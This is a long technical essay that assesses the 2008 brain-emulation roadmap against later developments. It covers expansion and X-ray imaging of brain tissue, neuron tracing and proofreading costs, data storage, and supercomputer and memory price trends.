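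Expansion does not break the diffraction limit. The microscope still cannot separate two points 100 nanometres apart, but after expansion those points are 1,600 nanometres apart. *ONE microscopy* (Shaib, Alawieh and Rizzoli, 2026) likewise describes the method as bypassing the limit by physically separating the fluorescent molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom had the physics right, but they assumed that the specimen would stay the same size. The shortage of stains also became less serious, because one protein dye outlines all the cells and antibodies reach their targets more easily in swollen tissue.

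### Tracing neurons with light

Tavakoli and colleagues imaged a piece of mouse cortex measuring 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres, about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, in 6.5 hours. The imaging rate was 17 million voxels per second, including the time spent moving the sample. Each voxel covered about 10 × 10 × 26 nanometres of the original tissue, roughly twice the volume of the roadmap's voxel.

To test whether people could follow neurons in such images, the team used mice in which a few neurons also made a green fluorescent protein. Two tracers who could not see the green signal followed 37 stretches of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. They took a wrong turn in one stretch over a total of 880 micrometres, or about one error per millimetre. Dendrites, the branches that receive input, carry protrusions called spines, where most excitatory synapses sit. In the cortex sample,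 an annotator could connect 93 percent of spine heads to their dendrite.

In a block of hippocampus, software correctly reproduced 92.8 percent of the links in hand-traced skeletons, which Tavakoli and colleagues consider comparable to the best results from electron microscopy. Automatic detection of complete excitatory synapses scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no missed synapses and no false detections. According to Google Research's *A new light on neural connections*, the method was the first to map all the neurons in a block of mouse brain tissue with a light microscope.

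However, the speed comes from a scan of the cortex and the software's accuracy from a scan of the hippocampus. The hippocampus images had twice as many layers for the same depth of tissue, and imaging the cortex that finely would have taken about twice as long.

PRISM, from the Californian research organisation E11 Bio, addresses a different problem. Fibres from different cells look alike, so a tracer who loses one may pick up the wrong one. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses carrying genes for 18 distinguishable proteins. Each infected cell made a random subset of these proteins, which spread through its branches and served as a barcode. The team expanded the tissue fivefold in a gel, then repeatedly stained and washed it,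 as in array tomography, to identify the proteins and five markers of synapses over 12 rounds of imaging.

Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if the image between them is missing. With barcodes, software traced about eight times farther before making an error than it did with light-microscope images of a single label. This does not show that PRISM is eight times better than electron microscopy. The software reconnected fibres across real gaps of about a micrometre and simulated gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

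The PRISM sample, about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, was ten times larger than LICONN's, but only 146 of its 298 cell bodies carried any barcode, and the rest can't appear in the wiring diagram. Among the labelled cells, 80 percent had a unique barcode. Park and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 labelled cells, only about half would. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 262,143 barcodes, but some barcodes are more common than others. The average cell made about four of the proteins, and some made only one.

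They suggest that 30 proteins could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. Thirty proteins allow over a billion combinations, which is certainly enough. Getting the viruses into every cell looks harder, and Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe the work so far as a pilot study. PRISM's voxels, at 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres, are also much coarser than LICONN's. Park and colleagues propose using barcodes with higher expansion and a stain for the whole tissue, which would combine the two methods.

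### Synapses in X-ray images

X-rays pass through millimetres of tissue, so in principle they could scan a block without slicing. The best results come from synchrotrons, large ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays.

Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, imaged a stained piece of mouse brain with X-ray ptychography at the Swiss Light Source. They moved the tissue through a narrow beam and recorded how it scattered the X-rays. A computer turned the scattering patterns into an image, and the team repeated the process from many angles to build a three-dimensional image, as a hospital CT scanner does. They reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in all three dimensions.

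The roadmap's table lists a finer resolution, 30 nanometres, but that figure was for thin specimens, without a demonstrated way to get the same detail in three dimensions. Since 2008, researchers have achieved similar detail throughout a volume of brain tissue.

Radiation damage makes further progress difficult. The dose needed rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so seeing detail five times finer takes 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 times the dose. Bosch and colleagues cooled the samples below −178°C, used software to correct for warping, and replaced the usual embedding resin with one from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Samples in ordinary resin lost material above 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> grays, the unit of absorbed radiation. Samples in the tougher resin withstood more than 1.15 × 10<sup>10</sup> grays, about 19 times as much. By the fourth-power rule, that gain improves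 the achievable resolution only about twofold.

The team then imaged the same samples with an electron microscope to check the X-ray results. In ordinary resin, annotators using the X-ray images found 65 percent of the synapses in randomly chosen small cubes, and 80 percent of the synapses they reported were real. The tougher resin seemed to give better results, but that test used only 29 cubes. Software still split or wrongly merged some of the thinner fibres.

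*Imaging spotlight* (Bosch, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) says that full tracing will require a resolution below 20 nanometres, enough to show every cell membrane. Improving the resolution from 38 to 20 nanometres takes about 13 times the X-ray dose if nothing else changes. Better contrast would help, and *X-ray nanotomography for connectomics* (Bosch Piñol, 2026) reports that drying the tissue to remove the material between its structures increases contrast two- to fourfold.

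The 38-nanometre image covered only about 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres, a smaller volume than many single cell bodies with their surroundings. Scans like this take several days, according to DI Europe's *X-Rays Enable High-Resolution 3D Brain Mapping at PSI*. An upgrade to the synchrotron should provide a hundred times more X-rays. In the Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, the physicist Ana Diaz says this could "in principle" mean volumes a hundred times larger. A volume that size would still be only 1/20,000 of a cubic millimetre.

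Holographic methods capture a wider area at once. Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier scan of a cube 100 micrometres wide at a resolution of about 100 nanometres. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (2025) found that a wide-beam form of ptychography and a holographic method gave similar contrast and resolution on one brain sample. Diaz and her co-authors think holographic methods may suit cubic-millimetre samples better, and want to image such volumes in under a week. Synchrotrons in Spain and France have committed to building facilities for this kind of work.

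### Prospects for a whole mammal brain

| Method | Tissue imaged (cubic millimetres) | Detail | Samples of this size in a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy (MICrONS and H01) | About 1 | 4 nm pixels, sections 34 to 40 nm thick | About 500 |
| PRISM | 0.01 | 35 × 35 × 80 nm voxels | 50,000 |
| LICONN | 0.001 | About 20 nm resolution sideways, 50 nm in depth | 500,000 |
| X-ray holography | 0.001 | About 100 nm resolution | 500,000 |
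| X-ray ptychography | 0.0000005 | 38 nm resolution | 1 billion |

Expansion has a better case than X-ray imaging for replacing electron microscopy. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it more mature and think it may scale more cheaply to mammals. A cubic millimetre makes 20 slices at the thickness LICONN uses, compared with about 25,000 ultrathin sections for an electron microscope, so expansion carries far fewer chances of losing a slice. Many laboratories already own suitable microscopes. Barcodes might also reduce the human labour of correcting traces, which could matter more than the price of imaging. E11 Bio (2024) estimated that imaging a mouse brain by electron microscopy would cost $300 million and correcting the traces would cost billions, although E11 Bio has an interest in making the alternative look attractive.

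Speed is a weaker argument, because at the rate Tavakoli and colleagues achieved, one microscope would need a little over nine months to image a cubic millimetre, not much less than the year the H01 microscope took. That rate also comes from a 6.5-hour run, so it doesn't account for the breakdowns and repeated scans that would occur over months of imaging. Imaging a mouse brain in five years would take about 80 such microscopes, or twice as many at the finer sampling used in the hippocampus. A thousand microscopes would need over a thousand years to image a human brain. Tavakoli and colleagues had not optimised the system for speed, so these figures may improve considerably.

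Sample depth is another obstacle, because the microscope's lens can focus only 600 micrometres into the gel, equivalent to less than 40 micrometres of original tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues got around this by imaging a layer, slicing most of it off and imaging the next, with enough overlap to join the two. In twelve rounds they imaged 205 micrometres of tissue. They also expanded slices 300 micrometres thick, and the images looked just as good. At sixteenfold expansion, however, a mouse brain would fill about two litres and a human brain more than five cubic metres.

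Distortion looks manageable within a small sample. Stretching tissue evenly doesn't change which neurons connect, and Tavakoli and colleagues found distortions similar to those in earlier expansion work. Consistency across thousands of slices is less certain. Their expansion factor varied by about 11 percent between samples, and the results depended on the batch of sodium acrylate, a gel ingredient. Park and colleagues had the same problem with sodium acrylate from commercial suppliers, so they arranged for chemists to make it for them.

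Larger machines would not solve the problem of preparing a human brain for scanning. PRISM's viruses take weeks in a living brain to produce the barcodes, so using PRISM on a person would mean infecting nearly all of their neurons before death. LICONN requires no genetic change, but Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated it on mouse brains that they had preserved through the bloodstream while the mice were under anaesthesia.

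Electron microscopy still looks like the safer choice for a first complete mouse brain, because it has already worked on samples a hundred to a thousand times larger than these expansion methods have. X-rays may be more useful alongside electron microscopy than in place of it. Samples survive X-ray imaging well enough to be examined with an electron microscope afterwards, so researchers could survey a block with X-rays before choosing which parts to cut.

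### Electron microscopy as the only method

Sandberg and Bostrom began their judgement about electron microscopy with "at present", and it stayed true for about seventeen years. In 2022, Sneve and Piatkevich, in *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy*, still treated a complete wiring map made with light as a goal. When Tavakoli and colleagues introduced LICONN in May 2025, they wrote that electron microscopy was the only technology that had so far allowed dense mapping. Their own results showed that LICONN could also do this for small blocks of tissue.

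Those results also suggest that the 5-nanometre requirement was stricter than necessary for tracing. LICONN's lateral resolution is about four times coarser, yet people could follow thin axons with few mistakes. Some spines remained untraceable, so finer resolution may still be useful.

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected light-microscope images to help programmers develop tracing software for later, sharper scans. Almost the reverse happened when Tavakoli and colleagues took tracing software from electron microscopy and trained it on light-microscope images.

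## Tracing neurons in the images

Building a model from brain images requires working out which outlines in adjacent sections belong to the same cell. Sandberg and Bostrom expected faster computers to make this practical. Software now does nearly all the tracing, but people still spend years correcting its mistakes. In a 2023 plan for mapping a mouse brain, the projected cost of these corrections was far higher than that of the imaging.

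### Tracing by hand

In 2008 people did most of this work by hand, drawing around each cell membrane in every image. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a rate of 1 to 2 hours per cubic micrometre, which they called "far too slow for even small cortical volumes". A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>9</sup> cubic micrometres, so tracing one would take 1 to 2 billion hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 500,000 to 1 million years of work for one person.

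A tracer can also draw a single line, called a skeleton, down the middle of each fibre. According to *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*, filling in whole cells by hand takes about 50 times longer than skeletonising them. If that ratio applied here, skeletonising a cubic millimetre would still take 10,000 to 20,000 working years, and the skeletons would not show how thick the fibres were.

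The roadmap describes three approaches used by the tracing software of the time. Some programs detected edges and joined them into outlines, and others reduced each cell to a skeleton. A third group started at a point inside a fibre and followed it for as long as the image looked continuous. Many of these programs modelled dendrites as plain cylinders, so they handled spines poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that programs trained on real examples performed better.

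The roadmap called image processing "a mature area" and said that handling the raw scans posed few problems apart from the quantity of data. It described interpreting the images as harder, and said this might hold up the first emulations because it took so much computation. But this bottleneck was unlikely to last, according to the roadmap, since running a large emulation would require much faster computers anyway.

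### How software learned to trace

Modern segmentation programs, which automatically divide images into separate cells, learn from examples. People colour in every cell in images of a small block of tissue. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training on this block adjusts them until the network can predict whether each voxel lies on a boundary between cells. Once the network has marked the boundaries in new images, other software groups the voxels between them into fragments and joins the fragments that seem to belong to the same neuron.

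Faint membranes can cause errors in this method, because a small gap in a boundary can lead it to merge two cells. Flood-filling networks, which Google researchers and their collaborators introduced in 2018, don't use a separate boundary map. As Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone*, the network starts at a single point and identifies everything else that belongs to the same object. It examines a small window of the image, fills in the area it classifies as part of the cell, moves the window to the edge of the filled region and repeats. This resembles the roadmap's third approach, except that the network has learned what the inside of a fibre looks like.

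Both methods process a small piece of tissue at a time. A person who can't tell whether two fragments belong together can zoom out and check whether they would look like a neuron if joined. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel et al., 2025) gave software a similar ability by representing neurons as clouds of points and training a network to predict, from the overall shape, which points belong together.

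PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, segments the images into fragments, proposes ways of assembling them, and scores how plausible each assembled shape is. Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, including Kenneth Hayworth, who attended the 2007 workshop, describe it in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*. In a block of mouse cortex, it reduced the error rate for axons about tenfold compared with the best earlier method.

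### Why rare errors matter

Segmentation goes wrong in two ways. A *split error* breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map loses every synapse beyond the break. A *merge error* joins parts of different neurons, so the map assigns one cell's synapses to another.

An axon passes through so many images that even a very reliable program will probably lose it somewhere. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon one millimetre long spans 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. Suppose the software has a probability p of making a mistake at each image, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of tracing the whole axon correctly is then

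(1 − p)<sup>50,000</sup>

If p is one in ten thousand, this comes to about 0.007, so fewer than one axon in a hundred would be traced without error. Tracing 95 percent of them correctly requires an error rate of about one in a million, or one in ten million for axons ten times longer.

In practice, tracing mistakes cluster where the images are bad. Zanichelli and colleagues identify misalignment between neighbouring images as a dominant cause, which suggests that Sandberg and Bostrom were too relaxed about basic image processing. They did, however, warn that damage along the edges of separately scanned blocks could make software lose track of long axons, and they called fixing this a high priority. Alignment has since improved greatly. One recent method leaves genuine misalignments in as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs.

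### Correcting flies, mice and humans

Correcting these errors is called proofreading. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes a process in which an expert examines the images alongside the three-dimensional shapes the software produced, rotates the shapes, and joins or separates pieces by hand.

*Focused Proofreading* (2014) reports that in an early production run, five to ten staff took about six months to correct 27,000 cubic micrometres of a fruit fly's visual system. If they worked on it full time, they managed roughly 3 to 5 cubic micrometres per person per hour, only a few times faster than the 2008 figure for tracing by hand.

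Ten years later, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented a complete connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. The project, FlyWire, put an automatic segmentation online where anyone with training could correct it. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the rest with help from volunteers. The work took about three million edits, or 22 per neuron, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

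A well-organised community can proofread a whole fly brain by hand, though estimates of the labour vary. Schons says that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, which comes to 23 to 35 working years for the whole brain. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) puts the manual proofreading of a fly connectome at 50 to 100 person-years.

Mouse neurons are much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it takes about 40 hours to correct the local part of a pyramidal cell's axon, which is among the hardest structures in the cortex to trace. If every neuron in the MICrONS block were that difficult, correcting all 100,000 or so would take 2,000 working years. Bae and colleagues had recorded more than a million edits by September 2024, but by January 2025 people had cleaned up only about 1,700 axons, belonging to roughly 2 percent of the neurons. In H01, the human sample,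 people had fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons, or 0.65 percent.

### The cost of a mouse brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging and tracing, compared with about $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. That is a 165-fold drop, though between different species. The worm connectome took 16 years of manual work (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*), but it cost only about $5 million in total because the worm has just 302 neurons.

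Proofreading alone costs about $400 in wages for a difficult mouse neuron, assuming 40 hours at an outsourced rate of $10 an hour. A laboratory that hires a reconstruction service might pay $500 to $1,000.

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, and that the project could take up to 17 years. Even at the low end, proofreading would cost more than twenty times as much as imaging. Divided among 70 million neurons, the proofreading comes to $100–300 each, so the estimate must assume that the average neuron is easier to proofread than a pyramidal cell. Zanichelli and colleagues put mouse proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion", so its cost is uncertain by a large factor.

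### Automating the corrections

Januszewski and colleagues calculate that PATHFINDER could make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates. If the cost of proofreading fell in proportion, it would drop from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

Schons gives the new pace as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. At that rate, the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 working years. A later result gives almost the same total. Januszewski and Rieger trained a program called MoGen on 1,795 corrected mouse axons to generate artificial ones, which then made up a tenth of PATHFINDER's training data. This reduced errors by 4.4 percent, which they say would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, the full job would take about 157 / 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years.

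The table compares these rates. The 2019 figure comes from a 90 × 90 × 60 micrometre block of mouse cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues say took 4,000 person-hours. The figure of 800 is PATHFINDER's rate divided by 84.

| Work | Cubic micrometres per person-hour |
|---|---|
| Hand tracing, as cited in 2008 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fly visual system, 2014 | 3 to 5 |
| Mouse cortex, 2019 | 120 |
| Earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain | 800 |
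| Mouse cortex with PATHFINDER, 2025 | 67,200 |

Tracing improved 67,000 to 134,000 times between the first row and the last, a span of 17 years. That is a tenfold improvement about every 3.4 years, faster than the 4.8 years Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for memory per dollar. But the rows do not describe exactly the same task, because hand tracers outlined every membrane, while the PATHFINDER test concerned axons. Fly tissue is also more crowded, with 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre compared with less than one in mammalian cortex.

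The PATHFINDER figure also comes from a single block with high-quality images. Software may do worse on tissue with torn or missing sections, and nobody has yet proofread a whole mouse brain at this pace. In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger wrote that checking by human experts was still the most time-consuming step. That September, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete male fruit fly connectome with over 166,000 neurons, and wrote that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

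Other tools have produced smaller savings. Huang and colleagues used software to attach loose fragments to neurons in the male fly, replacing about four person-years of manual work. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4 percent reduction in proofreading time. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) presents software that uses the detailed shapes of neurons to find and correct errors, but describes later proofreading as still necessary for large connectomes.

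The most direct test is whether software can make a proofreader's decisions. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 such decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly datasets. A network trained on them matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. Li and colleagues then adapted several openly available AI models that handle both images and text. The best scored 95 percent on splits and about 91 percent on merges, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

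An error rate of 5 to 9 percent across FlyWire's three million edits would mean 150,000 to 270,000 mistakes. In the test, the software is also given the places to check, while a proofreader has to find them first. A sensible system would let software handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. This could work, because Brown and colleagues found that their network's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on familiar kinds of data.

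Automated proofreading may work less well on human tissue. When Li and colleagues trained models only on fly and mouse data, the best one identified merge errors in human tissue with 77 percent accuracy. Without specialised training, two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored between 57 and 76 percent on fly and mouse proofreading, although newer models may do better.

### How much data a brain produces

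Sandberg and Bostrom called data handling a bottleneck "at present". They cited an estimate that images of a tenth of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, taken at 2.5 nanometres per pixel in 50-nanometre sections, would take up 73 terabytes after compression. Images of a whole human brain would take up a billion terabytes, or one zettabyte.

At that resolution, the small block contains 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> voxels, which take up 320 terabytes at one byte each, so the arithmetic is correct if the data are compressed about fourfold. A human brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres would then need 1.02 × 10<sup>9</sup> terabytes.

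The 2008 estimate implies 0.73 petabytes per cubic millimetre, but H01 takes up about 1.3 and the raw MICrONS data about 2.2, roughly 1.8 and 3 times as much. The teams used larger voxels than the estimate assumed, which should have reduced the total, so the difference comes from storing more data per voxel.

Scaling the two samples up to a human brain gives 1.8 to 3 zettabytes. The first estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, falls within that range, and their later one is half as large. The 2008 estimate is within a factor of three of all these figures, which makes it one of the roadmap's more accurate numbers. It was also one of the easiest to get right, because it depends mainly on brain volume and voxel size.

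A scan of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes would fill between an eighth and a sixth of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at about 16 zettabytes in 2025. They cite a method that compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming later neuron tracing. At that ratio, the human scan would take 16 to 22 exabytes, and a mouse brain scan would take about 8 petabytes instead of one exabyte.

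### Discarding the raw images

Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested avoiding the storage problem by having software process each batch of images as it came off the microscope, extract the cells and connections, and delete the images. Only a small buffer of raw data would be stored at once. They acknowledged that this was risky for an expensive scan of an irreplaceable human brain, but pointed out that sections collected on tape could be scanned again.

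MICrONS, H01 and FlyWire all kept their images. FlyWire could not have existed without the images that another team had taken of the fly's brain and released publicly. Dorkenwald and colleagues later realigned those images and segmented them again with newer software. If the first team had kept only its own tracing, FlyWire would have inherited its mistakes with no way to check them. Proofreaders also need to see the images while they work, which for a mammal means keeping them for years. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, the H01 team has made its data available for other researchers to proofread and refine.

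Deleting images also requires knowing in advance what matters. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, cut about a petabyte of detector data per second to 50 terabytes, but they have a good idea of what they are looking for. Zanichelli and colleagues think early brain reconstructions should keep enough raw data to show synaptic vesicles and other small structures, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. That uncertainty is also a reason for some caution about 128-fold compression, since images still good enough for tracing neurons may have lost finer details.

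The roadmap's backup plan of rescanning the tape works only if the tape survives, and the ion-beam method planned for the ten-cubic-millimetre mouse project would leave only the images. Discarding the images would be reckless for a first human brain, though it may become reasonable once software makes almost no mistakes and researchers agree on what to extract.

### Faster computers or better algorithms

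Sandberg and Bostrom were right that interpreting scans would be a bottleneck and that software could learn to find synapses. Programs have marked about 130 million synapses in the fly brain and 523 million in the MICrONS block. They were less accurate about how the bottleneck would disappear, because they treated interpretation mainly as a matter of computing cost, and most of the cost turned out to be human labour. Running a 2008 tracing program on a modern computer would make it faster but would not reduce its mistakes.

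The recent gains came mainly from better methods and more examples. PATHFINDER made fewer errors because it used the shape of the whole neuron, and MoGen improved it further by supplying more shapes for training. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of training data. But in Li and colleagues' synapse tests, a 12-billion-parameter model beat a 31-billion-parameter model from the same family on three of four tasks after the same training. Much smaller networks built for these tasks did about as well as the best large models.

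Those examples came from proofreaders. Every correction in FlyWire or MICrONS is also a labelled example for training the next program, so some of this expensive labour has helped reduce the cost of later connectomes. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that training on real data helped, but they did not predict that it would become the main source of progress.

Better hardware also accounts for some of the progress. Training networks on millions of images and running them over petabytes of data would have been impractical for a laboratory in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that differences in computing power and image quality rule out a clean historical trend for tracing methods, so the exact contribution of each factor is unknown.

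The forecast that interpretation would stop being the bottleneck now looks plausible for a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,750 times the volume, and proofreading it at PATHFINDER's pace would take around ten million working years. Faster computers don't speed up proofreaders, so the error rate would have to fall by several more factors of ten.

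## The price of memory and processing power

Sandberg and Bostrom extended the price trends of earlier decades to estimate when a million dollars would buy enough memory and processing power for an emulation. Memory is very far behind its projection, and a steep price rise in 2026 widened the gap. Supercomputers are also well behind. Graphics chips have beaten the more cautious of the roadmap's two price projections for processing, but only for low-precision calculations.

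### The trends in 2008

Most of the projections rest on historical price lists that John McCallum compiled. Sandberg and Bostrom adjusted the prices to 2007 dollars and fitted exponential curves to them. Memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. Disk storage per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.5 years since about 1980.

Processing power was harder to measure. FLOPS count arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part, and the count depends on how many bits represent each number. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64. Many chips handle 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers much faster but less precisely, so one machine can have several FLOPS ratings that differ by a factor of ten or more. The roadmap's tables don't list the precision an emulation needs.

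McCallum's processor records mostly counted simple instructions per second. Instructions per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, and FLOPS had grown a little more slowly, roughly as the 0.88th power of instructions. For ordinary computers this gives a decade time of 5.6 / 0.88 ≈ 6.4 years and the formula

millions of FLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10<sup>(t − 2007)/6.4</sup>

where t is the year. Sandberg and Bostrom were open about the uncertainty, and thought the 5.6 years could be anything from 3.5 to 8.7.

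Supercomputers had improved faster because their builders kept adding processors. Sandberg and Bostrom used data from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 fastest machines on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. They focused on the machine ranked 500th, which they thought an emulation project could realistically access. Performance at that rank grew tenfold every 3.92 years, compared with every 3.7 years for the full dataset.

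The ranking contains no prices, so they took one from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which reached 1.026 petaflops (1.026 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS) and cost about $100 million. They then assumed that performance per dollar would also grow tenfold every 3.7 years:

millions of FLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10<sup>(t − 2008)/3.7</sup>

This treats growth in speed as growth in speed per dollar, which is right only if the fastest machines keep costing the same. Sandberg and Bostrom had pointed out that supercomputers were getting faster partly by using more processors, which raises their price.

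### An error in the capacity dates

The Roadmap applied these trends to the requirements of each level to get the dates below. The FLOPS figures come from multiplying the number of parts in the model by the computation needed to update each one. The last column is a correction.

| Level | Memory needed (terabytes) | $1 million buys the memory | Processing needed (FLOPS) | $1 million buys the processing: ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected |
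|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 2019 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2019 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The printed supercomputer dates are all two tenfold gains in computing power, or 7.4 years, too early for the $1 million price in the column's heading. They start from one petaflop in 2008 and add 3.7 years for each tenfold increase, so 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS (an exaflop) arrives in 2008 + 3 × 3.7 ≈ 2019. But a petaflop cost $100 million in 2008. By the roadmap's own price formula, $1 million bought only 1.026 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS that year. Reaching 10<sup>18</sup> from there takes almost exactly five tenfold gains, or 18.5 years, which gives a date of 2026.

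The mistake is clearest in the advice under the table, where Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a project with a billion dollars to spend. This puts level 4 in 2008. An exaflop for a billion dollars would have been about a hundred times more computing power per dollar than Roadrunner, which had only just been built.

The column would have been a consistent projection if its heading had read "$100 million". The roadmap's main conclusion about hardware still holds after the correction, since the projected date for level 5 is still before mid-century. The dates for ordinary computers agree with their formula.

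### How the trends turned out

| Quantity | Precision | Projected | Achieved | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, November 2026 | 64-bit | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 45 times too optimistic |
| 500th supercomputer, November 2026 | 64-bit | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS | 2.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 175 times too optimistic |
| Supercomputer FLOPS per dollar, 2022 | 64-bit | 62 billion | 1.8 billion | 34 times too optimistic |
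| Consumer graphics chip, FLOPS per 2007 dollar | 64-bit | 2.3 billion in 2026 | 1.3 billion | 1.8 times too optimistic |
| Consumer graphics chip, FLOPS per 2007 dollar | 32-bit | 2.3 billion in 2026 | 80 billion | 35 times too pessimistic |
| Memory price per gigabyte, 2019 | – | $0.10 | $3 to $8 | 30 to 80 times too optimistic |
| Memory price per gigabyte, March 2026 | – | $0.0035 | $11.56 | 3,300 times too optimistic |

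The supercomputer and memory prices are not adjusted for inflation. Converting them to 2007 dollars would shrink the 2022 and 2026 errors by about a third.

### Supercomputers

The 2019 date was about three years too early for the world's fastest machine to reach an exaflop. The Next Platform reported in November 2021 that the newest ranking still had no exaflop machine. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first in 2022. It cost about $600 million, six times as much as Roadrunner, so the price projection was off by much more than the date.

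The gap has widened since then. In November 2026 the fastest machine was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500 (2026). The 2008 trend would have produced a machine of about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS, or 100 exaflops, by then. That is about five times the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list, which OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) gives as 19.57 exaflops.

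The 500th machine did worse against the roadmap's projection. The roadmap's formula for it contains a slip, because as printed it gives the machine nine million FLOPS in 2008, slower than a home computer. If the unit is millions of FLOPS, the formula makes sense and predicts about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS for late 2026. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the actual 500th machine ran at 2.857 petaflops (2.857 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS). Only seven machines on the list exceed 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS, so the computer that Sandberg and Bostrom expected a major emulation project to have would now be the eighth fastest in the world.

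Since June 2008, the speed of the fastest supercomputer has taken about 5.5 years to grow tenfold, and that of the 500th-fastest about 7.4 years. Growth at the bottom of the list has slowed further. In the six months to November 2026, the speed needed to make the top 500 rose by 7 percent, compared with the 34 percent expected from the 2008 trend.

The ranking has also become less complete. Only 27 of the 500 machines in November 2026 were new, the fewest ever, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware. The owners of these data centres often don't submit Linpack results. An unlisted machine of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS at 64-bit precision is still unlikely. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, gets 561 petaflops from 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. At that rate, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS would take about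 2.6 million H100s in one system.

Lower precision narrows the gap. A related test lets machines do most of the calculation with shorter numbers and then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that El Capitan, the second-fastest machine on Linpack, scores 16.7 exaflops on this test, more than nine times its 64-bit speed. This is still only a sixth of 10<sup>20</sup>, and the 2008 trend was based on 64-bit speeds.

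### Graphics chips

Graphics chips are the best test of the projection for ordinary computers. They contain thousands of small processors that do the same arithmetic on different data, which suits video games and neural networks. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,300 in 2007 dollars. Its theoretical peak is 105 teraflops (1.05 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS) at 32-bit precision but only 1.6 teraflops at 64-bit, because games rarely need the extra precision.

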